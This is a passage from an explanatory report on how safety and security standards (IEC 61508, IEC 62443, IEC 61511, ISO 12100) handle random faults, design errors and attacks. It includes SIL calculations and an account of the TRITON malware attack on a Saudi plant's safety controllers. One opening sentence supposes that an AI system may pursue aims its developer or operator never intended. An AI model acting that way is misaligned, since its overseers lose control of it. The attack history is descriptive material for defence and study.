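# How technical standards treat deliberate attack compared with accidental failure

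## Random faults, design mistakes and attacks

Technical standards are agreed documents on how to design, test and operate products and processes. Many of them protect people from dangerous equipment, and they treat harm differently depending on its cause. A valve can fail because it has corroded (a random fault), because an engineer specified the wrong valve (a design mistake), or because somebody broke into the plant's network and ordered it to stay open (an attack). Safety standards were developed to address random faults and design mistakes, while security standards were developed to address attacks, and for decades mostly different people wrote the two kinds. Equipment is now networked, so an intruder can reach the devices meant to prevent accidents. AI adds a further difficulty because an outsider can manipulate an AI system, and the system may also pursue aims that neither its developer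 nor its operator intended.

### What a standard is and who writes it

The European Union's standardisation law defines a standard as a technical specification that a recognised body adopts for repeated or continuous use and "with which compliance is not compulsory" (European Union, 2024). Two organisations in Geneva write most international standards on industrial safety. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) covers electrical and electronic technology, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covers most other subjects. Europe has three recognised bodies: CEN for general subjects, CENELEC for electrical ones and ETSI for telecommunications. CEN and CENELEC work through national delegations, while companies and other organisations take part in ETSI directly, according to the recitals of the law's original text, *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (European Union,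 2012). Sector bodies such as SAE International for vehicles and RTCA for aircraft electronics also publish their own documents.

Separate committees usually handle safety and security. IEC subcommittee 65A maintains IEC 61508, the general standard on functional safety, which is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. IEC 62443, the industrial security series, came largely from ISA99, a committee of the International Society of Automation, which worked with a different IEC group.

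A voluntary standard can still acquire legal force. In the EU this usually happens through a harmonised standard, which one of the three European standards bodies adopts at the European Commission's request to support a law. Once the Commission has published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a product that follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. Article 27(1) of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of products with digital elements, provides for this "presumption of conformity", and the glossary entry *Harmonised standard* quotes its wording. More than 3,600 such references support EU product law, according to Commission answers on the news site EUbusiness.

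The presumption covers only the legal requirements that the standard covers. A manufacturer that follows a standard dealing only with worn parts and design errors therefore has to show in some other way that it meets a legal duty to keep attackers out.

Lawmakers sometimes refer to a standard directly, which can make it mandatory, as a speaker pointed out at a hearing of the EU's advisory Economic and Social Committee (EESC's *Expert hearing*). If the standards bodies deliver nothing satisfactory, the Commission can issue common specifications instead, according to *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives* by KAN, a German body that deals with workplace safety standards.

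These rules may soon change, because in October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation to replace No 1025/2012. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, lists uncertainty about the legal status of harmonised standards among the problems that led to the revision. The Commission wants clearer deadlines and expects the average time to develop a standard to fall from six years to four, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). Following rulings of the European Court of Justice, the proposal would also give free access to standards developed under EU law. Parliament and Council must agree before it takes effect. For now, the IEC and ISO sell most of their standards, including IEC 61508, so the public often learns their exact wording from previews, textbooks and lecture notes.

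### Worn parts and mistakes

*Failures and Failure Classification*, a set of notes by the Norwegian reliability engineers Lundteigen and Rausand, quotes the definitions in IEC 61508, which separates failures by cause. A random hardware failure occurs at an unpredictable time, through physical degradation of the part. Nobody can say when a particular relay will stick, but the records of ten thousand relays yield a failure rate. Engineers usually take this rate as constant during the part's useful life, though it changes when the part is new or nearly worn out.

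A systematic failure has a definite cause, which can be removed only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or the documentation. The ILO Encyclopaedia, a reference work on workplace safety, gives errors in specification and design as the typical source. The slides add everyday examples, such as leaving the cover on a gas detector after commissioning or installing a valve in the wrong direction. The mistake can go unnoticed for years because it causes a failure only when a triggering condition arises, such as a gas leak in the case of the covered detector. The failure will recur with that condition until somebody corrects the mistake, and counting worn-out detectors does not help predict it.

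The distinction is less clear in practice than in the definitions. Lundteigen and Rausand observe that manufacturers' published failure rates include mainly random hardware failures, on the argument that good development methods have dealt with the rest. Users' records include both kinds, and users often experience higher rates than the manufacturers suggest. The ISO technical report ISO/TR 12489 even classes some human errors as random, such as a slip in a routine operation.

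### Where malice fits

IEC 61508 distinguishes two causes of failure without regard to intent. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) offers a broader scheme, which starts from a chain of events. A fault is the cause, for instance a wrong line of code. An error is the incorrect internal state that the fault produces, and a failure occurs when the error affects the system's external behaviour, so that the system stops delivering correct service.

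They then sort faults from eight viewpoints:

- whether the fault arises in development or in use
- whether it originates inside or outside the system
- whether nature or a human causes it
- whether it affects hardware or software
- whether the person behind it meant harm
- whether that person acted deliberately
- whether accident or incompetence explains it
- whether it is permanent or passing

Avizienis and colleagues classify faults by eight two-way choices, which would allow 256 combinations. They find 31 of these likely, since many of the others make no sense. For example, a fault caused by a cosmic ray cannot be deliberate.

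This scheme treats malice and deliberateness separately. A programmer who forgets to check the length of an input makes a mistake that is neither malicious nor deliberate. A designer who leaves out a protection to save money acts deliberately but without malice, as does an operator who knowingly breaks a procedure without realising what damage may follow. Much of what safety engineers call misuse is also deliberate but not malicious. Standards commonly require designers to allow for "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use that the maker did not intend but could expect from ordinary human behaviour. The operator who breaks a procedure may only want to get the job done, and a designer can often predict which shortcuts will tempt people.

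Malicious faults are those that somebody introduces to cause harm. Avizienis and colleagues write that "a malicious external fault is an attack", and they count system operators and administrators who exceed their rights as external attackers. They put hidden code that a hostile developer plants before delivery in a separate class, malicious logic. In ordinary usage, planting such code is also an attack, meaning a deliberate attempt to damage, alter, disable, steal or misuse something without authority.

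An external fault usually harms a system only when an internal fault enables it to, and Avizienis and colleagues call that internal fault a vulnerability. Their typical example is a software flaw such as an unchecked buffer, an area of memory that a program fills without checking whether the data fits. In safety terms, this is an ordinary systematic fault. They also compare an intrusion to a physical disturbance that gets in through missing shielding. Radiation can corrupt a memory chip, and so can a person who deliberately heats the chip with a hairdryer to get past its software protections.

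A design mistake and an attack can therefore both contribute to the same accident. Often the attacker creates the conditions that trigger a weakness the designer left in. This is why better engineering helps against both, though by different amounts. A flaw that only one input in a billion triggers may never matter in normal use, but an attacker who knows about it can enter that input deliberately.

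### How an opponent differs from chance

Anderson and Needham, in *Programming Satan's Computer* (1995), studied this problem in cryptographic protocols, the exchanges of messages that machines use to identify each other and authorise payments. They showed that designers kept getting even protocols of two to five messages wrong, because an opponent on the network can alter messages at will. The designer in effect has to program a computer that gives wrong answers "at the most inconvenient possible moment". Anderson and Needham called this Satan's computer and contrasted it with Murphy's, which Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, explains as the ordinary machine subject to random errors and mistakes.

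An attacker looks for the worst case. Anderson and Needham describe prepayment electricity meters that accepted tokens bought from a shop. The designers had protected the amount of credit on the token but not the tariff code. Random damage to that code would have produced all sorts of tariffs, few of them useful to anyone. A forger could choose a tariff of a fraction of a cent per kilowatt hour, and the meter would run almost forever.

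Unlike random faults, attackers can also learn how to exploit a weakness and teach others to do it. One large British bank stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the magnetic strip of the cash card, so that machines could check it while the central computers were busy overnight. Nothing tied the PIN to the account number. A criminal with a card-encoding machine found that he could write somebody else's account number onto his own card, keep his own PIN and withdraw the victim's money. He showed other criminals how to do it. At least two criminal trials followed, and the bank had to move to fully online checking.

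This also makes a clean record weaker evidence when the threat is attack rather than random failure. A protocol that Denning and Sacco published in 1982 contained a serious flaw that nobody reported for twelve years. Another, which Needham co-wrote, lasted seventeen years before Gavin Lowe found that a third party could relay messages between two users and impersonate one of them. Twelve years without trouble would be good evidence that a pump is reliable, but for the 1982 protocol it showed only that nobody had reported the flaw. Once the flaw was public, anyone could use it.

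A single discovery can also defeat many devices at once. In one satellite television system, someone obtained a secret key, possibly by probing the chip in a single smartcard, and that key could reactivate other cards the broadcaster had disabled. Such attacks cost the industry hundreds of millions of pounds.

Anderson and Needham's own evidence qualifies the picture of a diabolical opponent. Surveys of banking systems and utility meters found that the great majority of real security failures came from people opportunistically exploiting blunders in design and management, and few of these attackers were geniuses. The cases also come from fields where successful fraud paid in cash and many people had reason to try it. They show what a motivated opponent can do, but not how often one will attack a chemical works, for example.

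### Two protective channels

Safety engineers' favourite defence against failure is to install a spare, and here the difference between chance and an opponent shows up in the arithmetic. Suppose that a pressure vessel has two protective channels, each with its own sensor, controller and valve, and that either can shut the process down alone. Each fails to act 1 time in 1,000 when needed. (IEC 61508 ties its grades of reliability, the safety integrity levels, to figures of this sort.) If the failures are independent, both channels fail together with probability

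0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001, or 1 time in 1,000,000.

Now suppose that 5% of each channel's failures come from a cause that affects both, such as a flood in the equipment room or a technician who calibrates both sensors wrongly. The shared part is 0.05 × 0.001, or 0.00005. The remaining 95% still have to coincide by chance, which adds 0.00095 × 0.00095, less than 0.000001. The total is about 5 in 100,000, some fifty times worse than with full independence. A third identical channel would bring the figure down to 1 in 1,000,000,000 if the failures were fully independent, but with the shared cause it stays at about 5 in 100,000.

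Engineers know this problem as common-cause failure. Rausand, in *System Reliability Theory*, counts a layer of protection as independent only if its designers can demonstrate that it has no potential for common-cause failure with the other layers they claim. The IEC's public catalogue entry for part 6 of IEC 61508 (IEC, 2010) lists an annex with a method for quantifying such failures, but only "hardware-related" ones. Design mistakes are harder to guard against because two identical channels contain the same mistake, so the condition that triggers it in one will trigger it in the other. Avizienis and colleagues accept identical channels as protection against physical faults, assuming that hardware fails independently. They call for separately designed channels to protect against design faults that recur reliably.

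An attacker with a method that works on the controller can use it on both channels. If the method succeeds with probability *q*, both channels fail with probability *q*, not *q* squared, so the second channel adds no protection. The original figure of 1 in 1,000 is also of little use here, because it assumes that a dangerous rise in pressure and a broken channel coincide by chance. An attacker with enough access can disable the channels first and then raise the pressure.

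Using separate designs for the two channels also helps against attack, since the attacker may need two methods. Avizienis and colleagues cite proposals to use varied designs against viruses and varied servers against intrusions. Multiplying the attacker's chances of success against each channel would still underestimate the risk that both fail, because one person is working on both and a single stolen password or maintenance laptop may give access to each.

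Finding a value for *q* is harder. Avizienis and colleagues wrote in 2004 that evaluating security against intentional faults was considered unfeasible, or its results not significant, because it had no accepted basis in probability theory. They said accidental design faults presented the same difficulty. People still dispute whether an attack has a probability at all. Without a number to check, assessors examine how developers built the system, and in some cases award a grade for the methods they used.

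## Industrial plants: IEC 61508, IEC 62443 and the TRITON attack

A refinery or chemical plant normally has two layers of automation. The basic process control system keeps temperatures, pressures and flows at the values the operators set. A separate safety instrumented system shuts the process down if a dangerous condition arises, for example by closing a feed valve when the pressure in a vessel passes a limit. Engineers call each such task a safety function. IEC 61508 covers the electronics and software that perform safety functions, IEC 61511 adapts it to process plants, and IEC 62443 covers the security of the same equipment.

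In 2017 intruders installed malicious software, later named TRITON, on the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Manufacturers design such controllers to IEC 61508, so the incident showed how equipment built to withstand accidental failures performed against a deliberate attack.

### How IEC 61508 deals with chance

Engineers who follow IEC 61508 first identify the hazards of a process, then estimate how severe the harm could be and how often it would occur. If the risk is higher than the company or its regulator will tolerate, they redesign the process or add safety functions. How far the risk exceeds the tolerable level determines how reliable each function has to be. Suppose the pressure in a vessel would rise dangerously once in ten years, and the company will tolerate a burst once in 2,000 years. The safety function may then fail at most once in every 200 times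 the pressure rises dangerously.

IEC 61508 sorts targets for dangerous failures of safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. If a function has to act no more than once a year, engineers set the target as an average probability of dangerous failure on demand. If it acts more often or continuously, they set it as an average frequency of dangerous failures per hour.

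| Level | Probability of dangerous failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The vessel's target of 0.005 falls in SIL 2. Nobody may set a target below the SIL 4 band for a single electronic safety system. The public sample of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the standard's third edition, explains that these limits represent what relatively complex systems can currently achieve.

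To see how a design earns its level, take a single channel made up of a sensor, a controller and a valve. On average it suffers one undetected dangerous failure per million hours. "Undetected" means that the channel's own diagnostics do not reveal the failure, so it stays hidden until somebody tests the channel. Technicians do this once a year, or every 8,760 hours. Immediately after a test the channel works. Just before the next one, the probability that it has failed is about 0.000001 × 8,760, or 0.00876. The probability rises almost in a straight line between tests, and the plant may need the channel at any moment, so the average is half the final value:

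0.000001 × 8,760 ÷ 2 = 0.00438, or about 1 time in 230.

That is within SIL 2. Testing every six months would halve the figure to 0.0022, which is still SIL 2.

To do better, the designers add a second channel. If 5% of each channel's failures again have a shared cause, that part contributes

0.05 × 0.00438 = 0.000219.

For the other 95%, each channel has a probability of 0.95 × 0.00876, or 0.00832, of having failed just before the yearly test, and the probability for both is the square of that. A quantity that grows with the square of time averages a third of its final value, so this part contributes

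0.00832 × 0.00832 ÷ 3 = 0.000023.

The total is about 0.00024, or 1 time in 4,100, which is within SIL 3. The shared cause accounts for 90% of it. With fully independent channels, the figure would be 0.000026, which would meet SIL 4. This simplified calculation leaves out repair time and failures that tests miss. IEC 61508 also restricts which designs can qualify for a given level, regardless of the calculated figure.

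None of these figures includes mistakes in specification, design or software. The IEC draft accepts that engineers cannot in general quantify the probability of such systematic failures, but it lets them treat the numerical target as achieved if they have met all the standard's requirements. Many of those requirements concern the development process. The company has to plan and document each phase of the system's life, from first concept to decommissioning, and use competent staff. It has to verify each step, validate the finished system, control later modifications and have sufficiently independent people assess the work. A SIL 3 label therefore combines a calculated failure rate with a judgement that careful work has kept design mistakes rare enough.

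### What IEC 61508 requires about attackers

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, still the current one, deals with attackers mainly in clause 7.4.2.3, on identifying hazards. *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016*, a critical chapter on the two standards, quotes the clause. Engineers must identify hazards under all reasonably foreseeable circumstances, including faults, foreseeable misuse and "malevolent or unauthorised action". If they find that a malevolent action is reasonably foreseeable, "a security threats analysis should be carried out". In standards, "should" marks a recommendation rather than a requirement. Engineers must therefore consider whether an attack could create a hazard, but the standard only recommends the threat analysis and a vulnerability analysis for any threats they identify.

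Notes in IEC 61508 refer readers to IEC 62443 for the content of these analyses. The scope clause excludes requirements for security policies and services. No clause in Part 2, on hardware, mentions security. Part 3, on software, requires a component's safety manual to give details of any security measures that "may have been implemented", so a supplier can comply without implementing any.

Much depends on what counts as reasonably foreseeable. Before 2017, no malware aimed at a safety system was publicly known, so a plant owner could have argued in good faith that such an attack was not foreseeable, but that argument is much harder to make now.

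The chapter describes three ways in which an intruder can upset a safety analysis. One is to create a hazard directly, such as by letting too much reactant into a reactor that generates its own heat. Another is to make a rare hazard frequent. In the vessel example, the single channel met its SIL 2 target because the pressure would rise only once in ten years, which gives a burst about once in 2,300 years. If malware makes the pressure rise every month, it will almost always rise before the next yearly test can reveal a hidden failure in the channel. Bursts then become about as frequent as the failures themselves, at one per million hours or about once in 114 years. The channel now meets only SIL 1 on the per-hour scale, although nobody has touched the safety equipment.

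The intruder can also disable the safety function. If there were a 1% chance that an intruder had disabled both channels by the time the pressure rose, the two-channel system would fail about 1 time in 100 instead of 1 time in 4,100, which would lower it from SIL 3 to SIL 1. I invented the 1% because nobody has the records to estimate the real probability. The SIL calculation has no term for deliberate disabling.

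The chapter compares the standards' requirements with weaknesses that Chatham House, a British research institute, found at civil nuclear plants in 2015. Staff had charged phones and tablets from USB ports in control rooms. In 1992 a contractor working remotely had unknowingly loaded malware into a plant's control system through a protected connection. Some devices still had their factory passwords. According to the chapter, the measures that IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 require would eliminate none of the weaknesses on Chatham House's list. A general standard can reasonably leave such details to a specialised one, but IEC 61508 only recommends the analysis that would lead an engineer to the specialised standard.

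### The security risk assessment in IEC 61511

The 2016 edition of IEC 61511 went further for process plants. Under clause 8.2.4, plants must carry out a security risk assessment of the safety instrumented system. The assessment has to describe:

- the devices it covers, including anything connected to the safety system
- the threats that could exploit weaknesses, both intentional attacks and human error
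- the possible consequences and their likelihood
- the measures taken against the threats, and any further risk reduction the system needs

The security risk assessment has to cover the phases of the system's life, from design to maintenance. Clause 11.2.12 requires a design with "the necessary resilience against the identified security risks". Other clauses require access protection for the interface that engineers use to change the safety program or bypass a function. According to a note, the plant owner usually holds the information needed for the assessment, so the duty can fall on the owner instead of the equipment supplier.

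These requirements are binding on anyone who claims to follow the standard, but the standard does not define how much resilience is necessary. The critical chapter also points out that the standard requires access control without any guidance on who should have access. For example, a plant might admit its security guards because they already protect the site. Guards who patrol in pairs can watch each other's movements, but one may not be able to see what the other is typing.

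In *Addressing the Security Requirements in Functional Safety Standard IEC 61511-1:2016*, Cusimano and Gale (2018), of the engineering firm aeSolutions, counted 479 pages in the documents the standard recommends for further guidance and found no concise explanation of how to comply. They recommend a method modelled on the hazard studies that process engineers already use. An assessment team visits the site, traces every connection to the safety system and looks for weaknesses such as undocumented links. Operators, engineers, IT staff and safety specialists then meet in a workshop. They choose a serious accident from the plant's existing hazard study, one that a control failure could start or that the safety system is supposed to prevent, and work out who could cause it deliberately, by what action and through which weakness. Cusimano and Gale count outside contractors with extensive access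 rights among the possible attackers, and they report that authorised users account for a significant proportion of attacks on industrial control systems.

The team scores the severity of the accident on the same scale as in the safety study. It cannot score likelihood in the same way, because there is "no database of frequencies for cyber events". Participants instead rank the scenarios against one another by threat, known weaknesses and existing protections. Cusimano and Gale argue that security risk can still be assessed, noting that the people who protect the Olympic Games have to do so. Their method gives an owner a defensible order of priorities, but not a probability that could be added to the SIL calculation.

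### Zones, conduits and security levels in IEC 62443

IEC 62443 is written to protect against attackers. It defines an attack as an assault that "derives from an intelligent threat", meaning a deliberate attempt to evade a system's security. A later IEC report reprints this definition, which covers insiders who have permission to use a system but use it in unapproved ways. Outside attackers range from "amateur pranksters" to organised criminals, terrorists and hostile governments.

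The series protects a plant by dividing it into zones, which are groups of equipment with the same security needs. The communication links between zones are grouped into conduits. One zone might contain the safety controllers and the workstation used to program them, while another contains the ordinary process controllers. The conduit between them could pass readings from the safety system to the operators' screens and block every command in the other direction. Under IEC 62443-3-2, engineers define the system to be assessed, partition it into zones and conduits, assess the risk for each one, set a target security level and document the resulting requirements.

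The security levels (SLs) describe the attacker that a zone, a conduit or a component should withstand.

| Level | Violation | Means | Resources | Skills | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL 1 | Casual or coincidental | – | – | – | – |
| SL 2 | Intentional | Simple | Low | Generic | Low |
| SL 3 | Intentional | Sophisticated | Moderate | Specific to industrial control systems | Moderate |
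| SL 4 | Intentional | Sophisticated | Extended | Specific to industrial control systems | High |

Security level (SL) 1 in IEC 62443 covers an employee who changes a setting by clicking on the wrong screen, while SL 4 covers a government team that studies a particular controller for a year. The standard distinguishes the level a zone needs (the target), the level a product can reach when properly configured (the capability) and the level the installed system provides (the achieved level). A plant can buy a controller with a high capability and still achieve a low level by connecting it carelessly.

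Layers of protection serve a different purpose in IEC 62443 than in the SIL calculation. The standard defines defence in depth as layers of protection "with the intent to delay if not prevent an attack". The delay is useful only if somebody notices the intruder in the meantime and responds.

### Why a SIL cannot be converted into an SL

Both scales run from 1 to 4, but they measure different things, so a SIL 3 function does not necessarily need SL 3 protection. A SIL applies to a safety function and corresponds to a range of failure probabilities, while an SL applies to a zone, a conduit or a component and describes an attacker's abilities. The SL does not indicate how often such an attacker will appear or how often the protection will fail.

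A remote intruder cannot attack a SIL 3 shutdown built from hard-wired relays with no network connection, whereas a SIL 1 function on a networked controller that several contractors can access may need much stronger protection. A security level can also become outdated faster than a SIL. Records of worn relays remain useful for years, but the publication of a single software flaw can lower a zone's achieved security level overnight without changing the failure rate of any part. Drawing on their work at the automation company ABB, Walkington and Sugavanam (2019) write in *Developing a Combined Lifecycle Management Approach for Both Functional Safety and Security* that historical data on attacks is largely unavailable and may be of limited use for forecasting, because attackers keep changing their methods.

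Even so, they suggest that a plant's SL will generally be higher than its SIL, because an attack can affect many systems at once, as a common-cause failure can. They add that a SIL usually relates to the risk to an individual, while an SL may relate to the risk to society. They are right to be concerned about scale, because an analysis that considers the loss of one safety function at a time will miss an attack that disables the shutdown system, the fire pumps and the telephones together. But SLs and SILs have no common unit, so SL 3 is not "higher" than SIL 2, and the comparison does not help an engineer choose an SL.

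*Cyber-security meets functional safety*, by the consultancy Risktec, describes SILs as very precisely defined and SLs as "much more subjective". This somewhat overstates the contrast, since the part of a SIL that covers design mistakes also rests on judgement. Risktec also observes that many methods for preventing design mistakes resemble those that protect against attack. Strict control of software changes, for example, helps with both. A plant can therefore reuse safety work as evidence in its security assessment, but it still has to choose its security levels separately.

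### How IEC TR 63069 divides the work

If the grades cannot be converted, two teams have to coordinate their work in some other way. IEC TR 63069, a technical report, gives guidance, but no requirements, for applying IEC 61508 and IEC 62443 together. Its public preview (IEC, *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation...*, 2019) contains the main definitions. The "safety domain" is the activities that assigned people carry out under IEC 61508, together with their results, and the "security domain" is the equivalent for IEC 62443. A "security environment" is an area where all relevant security countermeasures are "in place and effective".

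This last definition largely determines how the work is divided. The security team builds and maintains a protected environment, and the safety team designs its functions to operate inside it. According to the table of contents, the two teams' risk assessments feed into a higher-level one, with a trade-off analysis for conflicts between them. For instance, a password on a control panel keeps intruders out but can delay an operator in an emergency. Further chapters cover coordination over the system's life and incident handling.

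Safety and security standards define some of the same terms differently. IEC 62443 defines a countermeasure partly as something that minimises the harm an attack can cause. TR 63069 adds a note that this wording does not relate to functional safety, where "harm" means injury or damage to health, property or the environment. The report's table of terms with more than one definition runs over several pages.

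Dividing the work this way lets specialists concentrate on what they know, so safety engineers do not have to guess at attackers' motives. But the safety case then assumes that the security countermeasures work, which the safety team may be unable to check. If an intruder gets past the countermeasures, the plant no longer matches the environment assumed in the safety case, and the failure probabilities calculated for that environment no longer apply.

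Peter Ladkin, a German safety specialist who worked on the revision of IEC 61508, calls the report "awful" in *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published* (2022), a message to other specialists. Ladkin says the IEC was then considering whether to turn the report into a technical specification, which would contain requirements, although the text had hardly changed. Ladkin blames companies avoiding responsibility and liability, and engineers who know little about computer security. The message does not go through the report's defects one by one, so it is better evidence of a dispute inside the committees than of what is wrong with the text. The IEC's catalogue still lists the 2019 report.

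A competing approach was a joint life cycle for safety and security. The IEC published it as a preliminary document, *Lifecycle requirements for functional safety and security for IACS* (2020), which it withdrew in January 2025. Other experts want to merge the safety and security analyses into one.

### What happened in the TRITON attack

Official American accounts describe the target only as a foreign refinery or a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. Idaho National Laboratory's *TRITON Malware Attack Against Petro Rabigh* (2022), a case study funded by the US Department of Energy, identifies the target as Petro Rabigh, a very large refining and chemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast.

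The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) reports that the intruders first got into the company's office and plant networks, then moved to the safety system. There they installed malware on Schneider Electric's Triconex safety controllers, gaining complete remote control of the system. The FBI dates the malware's use to June and August 2017. It calls TRITON the first attack designed to allow physical damage, environmental harm and loss of life if a plant ran in an unsafe condition.

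The plant shut down twice. Each outage lasted about a week and caused a large loss of production, a responder named Gutmanis told CyberScoop. On the evening of 4 August, two emergency shutdown systems took part of the complex offline while engineers in the control room saw nothing unusual on their screens or in the plant, according to an extract in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *The Inside Story Of The World's Most Dangerous Malware*. The original E&E News article relied on unpublished documents and on interviews, many of them with anonymous sources.

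The June shutdown should have revealed the attack, but Schneider blamed a mechanical failure of the shutdown system, according to Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known*. Gutmanis, whose account the article also draws on, called Schneider's investigation insufficient and said the malware had infected six controllers. Gutmanis was moving to a security company at the time and had criticised Schneider's handling, so this is one participant's version. But the FBI's dates are consistent with this account, since the intruders were able to use the malware again two months later.

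The US government attributes TRITON to a research institute controlled by the Russian government, and in 2021 a grand jury indicted one of the institute's programmers. According to the Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, the conspirators designed the malware so that equipment would run unsafely while appearing to run normally. The indictment alleges that in 2018 they researched similar refineries in the United States and tried unsuccessfully to break into their owner's computers. If these unproven allegations are right, the attackers had government backing and specialised knowledge of one model of controller, which would match the attacker described in SL 4.

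### What the fault detection did and did not do

The controllers had the kind of protection that IEC 61508 encourages. According to *TRISIS Malware* (2017), a report by the industrial security company Dragos, a Triconex controller contains three processors that run the same program and vote on every result. If one disagrees with the other two, the controller takes it out of service. An electrical disturbance that corrupts one processor therefore cannot cause a wrong safety decision. The report adds that such controllers have error-correcting memory and favour a safe shutdown over continued operation when something fails.

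This protection worked in one important respect. According to the FBI, the malware contained bugs, and several controllers detected the resulting anomaly and put the plant into a safe state. They responded as they would have to an accidental fault. Schneider's executives said in a briefing reported by Automation World that the system had done its job by shutting down operations.

That is a fair description of the shutdown. But the controllers had not stopped the attackers from installing the malware, and they detected it only because the attackers had made mistakes. Voting protects against a fault in one processor. If an attacker makes the same change in all three without errors, their outputs will match and voting will not detect the change.

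The controllers also could not indicate that the cause was malicious. An emergency shutdown looks much the same whether a part has failed or somebody has tampered with the program, and in June people looked for a failed part. Dark Reading notes that safety systems usually belong to the engineering department, not the security team, so the plant's first warning reached people trained to handle breakdowns. IEC TR 63069, published two years later, has a chapter on preparing for and handling incidents, but its advice is not binding.

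People still disagree about how close the plant came to disaster. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2017) passed on an American assessment that the malware alone "does not do anything catastrophic". A safety system does not control the process, so disabling it leaves a properly running plant undisturbed. The danger would come from a second attack that upset the process at the same time, or from an ordinary accident while the safety system was disabled. Dragos thought deliberate physical destruction less likely than a forced shutdown, because destruction would require detailed knowledge of the plant and of any remaining mechanical protections, such as relief valves. The FBI, writing after a much longer investigation, stressed the potential for loss of life. These judgements are compatible, because the intruders had removed, or could remove, the protection against an accident, but there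 is no public evidence that they had prepared to cause one.

Early reports also differed on whether the controllers had a flaw. Dragos wrote in December 2017 that the malware used no inherent vulnerability in Schneider's products. SecurityWeek's *Triton Malware Exploited Zero-Day in Schneider Electric Devices* later reported that the malware had exploited a previously unknown vulnerability. The vulnerability was a design mistake that had gone undetected in a product developed under rules intended to prevent such mistakes.

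Separating the networks better would have made the attack harder. Schneider's installation advice, repeated in the Canadian alert, was to put safety systems on isolated networks, using the zones and conduits of IEC 62443, and to keep the controllers in locked cabinets. Dragos describes plants that instead run the control and safety systems on one network because it saves wiring and lets operators see safety data on their normal screens. The attack therefore cannot show whether fully applying IEC 62443 would have kept the intruders out. Ladkin recalls a senior safety engineer at a very large company telling colleagues that nobody could do anything effective about TRITON. Ladkin disagrees, and argues that about 90% of published vulnerabilities in industrial products come from one preventable kind of programming mistake, failing to restrict what a program accepts as input.

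### Which standards changed afterwards

Within a year, in June 2018, Schneider released a version of the controller that fixed the flaw, but the FBI warned in 2022 that plants were still using older versions.

The standards changed more slowly. IEC 61511 has required a security risk assessment since 2016, so the requirement was not a response to TRITON. The series that IEC (2026) sells still contains the 2016 main part with a 2017 amendment. IEC 62443-3-2, which sets out the procedure for zones and conduits, appeared in 2020, but the committees had drafted the procedure before the attack became public. TR 63069 was published in 2019 as guidance. IEC TS 63074, *Safety of machinery* (2023), now covers factory machinery, and its scope concentrates on intentional malicious actions. None of these documents made the security recommendations in IEC 61508 binding.

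The obvious place to do that was the third edition of IEC 61508. When the first full draft went to national committees in 2022, Ladkin wrote that cybersecurity was "essentially completely left out". The 2025 draft was a little stronger. It required engineers to consider malevolent and unauthorised actions during the hazard and risk analysis, for all relevant phases of the system's life. It repeated that the standard set no other requirements on malevolent action, but added that if a cybersecurity assessment identified a reasonably foreseeable risk, it was "essential that measures be taken" throughout the life of the system and its software. Another clause excluded from the standard the precautions needed to keep unauthorised people from damaging a safety system.

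Voting on the final draft of Part 1 closed on 13 November 2026, according to the catalogue entry for IEC (2026), which still lists the edition as in development. The 2010 edition applies until the IEC publishes the new one. The scope in the entry still excludes requirements on malevolent action, except in the hazard and risk analysis, and now applies this exclusion to the whole IEC 61508 series. It refers readers to IEC 62443 for security and to TR 63069 for coordinating safety and security. It no longer includes the 2025 draft's sentence about essential measures. Part 2, on hardware, adds requirements on common-cause failures and diagnostic functions, according to its own IEC entry.

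## Factory machines: workers who bypass guards and outsiders who tamper with controls

A factory worker who disables a safety device is usually trying to get the job done. Saws, presses and packaging lines have guards, which are physical barriers around the dangerous parts. Many guards have an interlock, a device that stops the machine when somebody opens the guard. The interlock has a switch and an actuator, the part that moves with the guard. Workers can defeat the interlock by fixing a spare actuator to the switch, so that the control system registers the guard as closed even when it is open.

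Safety experts estimate that people tamper with safeguards on a quarter of all machines, according to *Prevent the defeating of safeguards*, a page by Germany's statutory accident insurers (DGUV). DGUV links thousands of accidents a year to this tampering.

Under the scheme of Avizienis and colleagues, a worker who bypasses a guard acts deliberately but not maliciously. Machinery standards have dealt with such acts for years. Requirements about attackers came later, partly in separate documents, and there is at least one kind of act that neither set of requirements covers.

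### How a designer predicts a shortcut

ISO 12100 is the general standard for designing safe machines. The 2010 edition is still current, but a revision is under way. ISO (2025) circulated a second draft in October 2025, and the Greek standards body has put the full text online. A third draft followed in July 2026, according to BSI's catalogue entry *BS EN ISO 12100 Safety of machinery* (2026). The German standards body DIN took comments until 14 September.

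The second draft's examples of reasonably foreseeable misuse include taking the path of least resistance and acting under pressure to keep the machine running. The designer lists the tasks people perform on the machine, including clearing jams and finding faults, and estimates the severity and probability of the harm each could cause. The estimate must account for the possibility of workers defeating a safeguard and their incentive to do so. A safeguard creates an incentive if, for example, it slows production, is hard to use or prevents the task.

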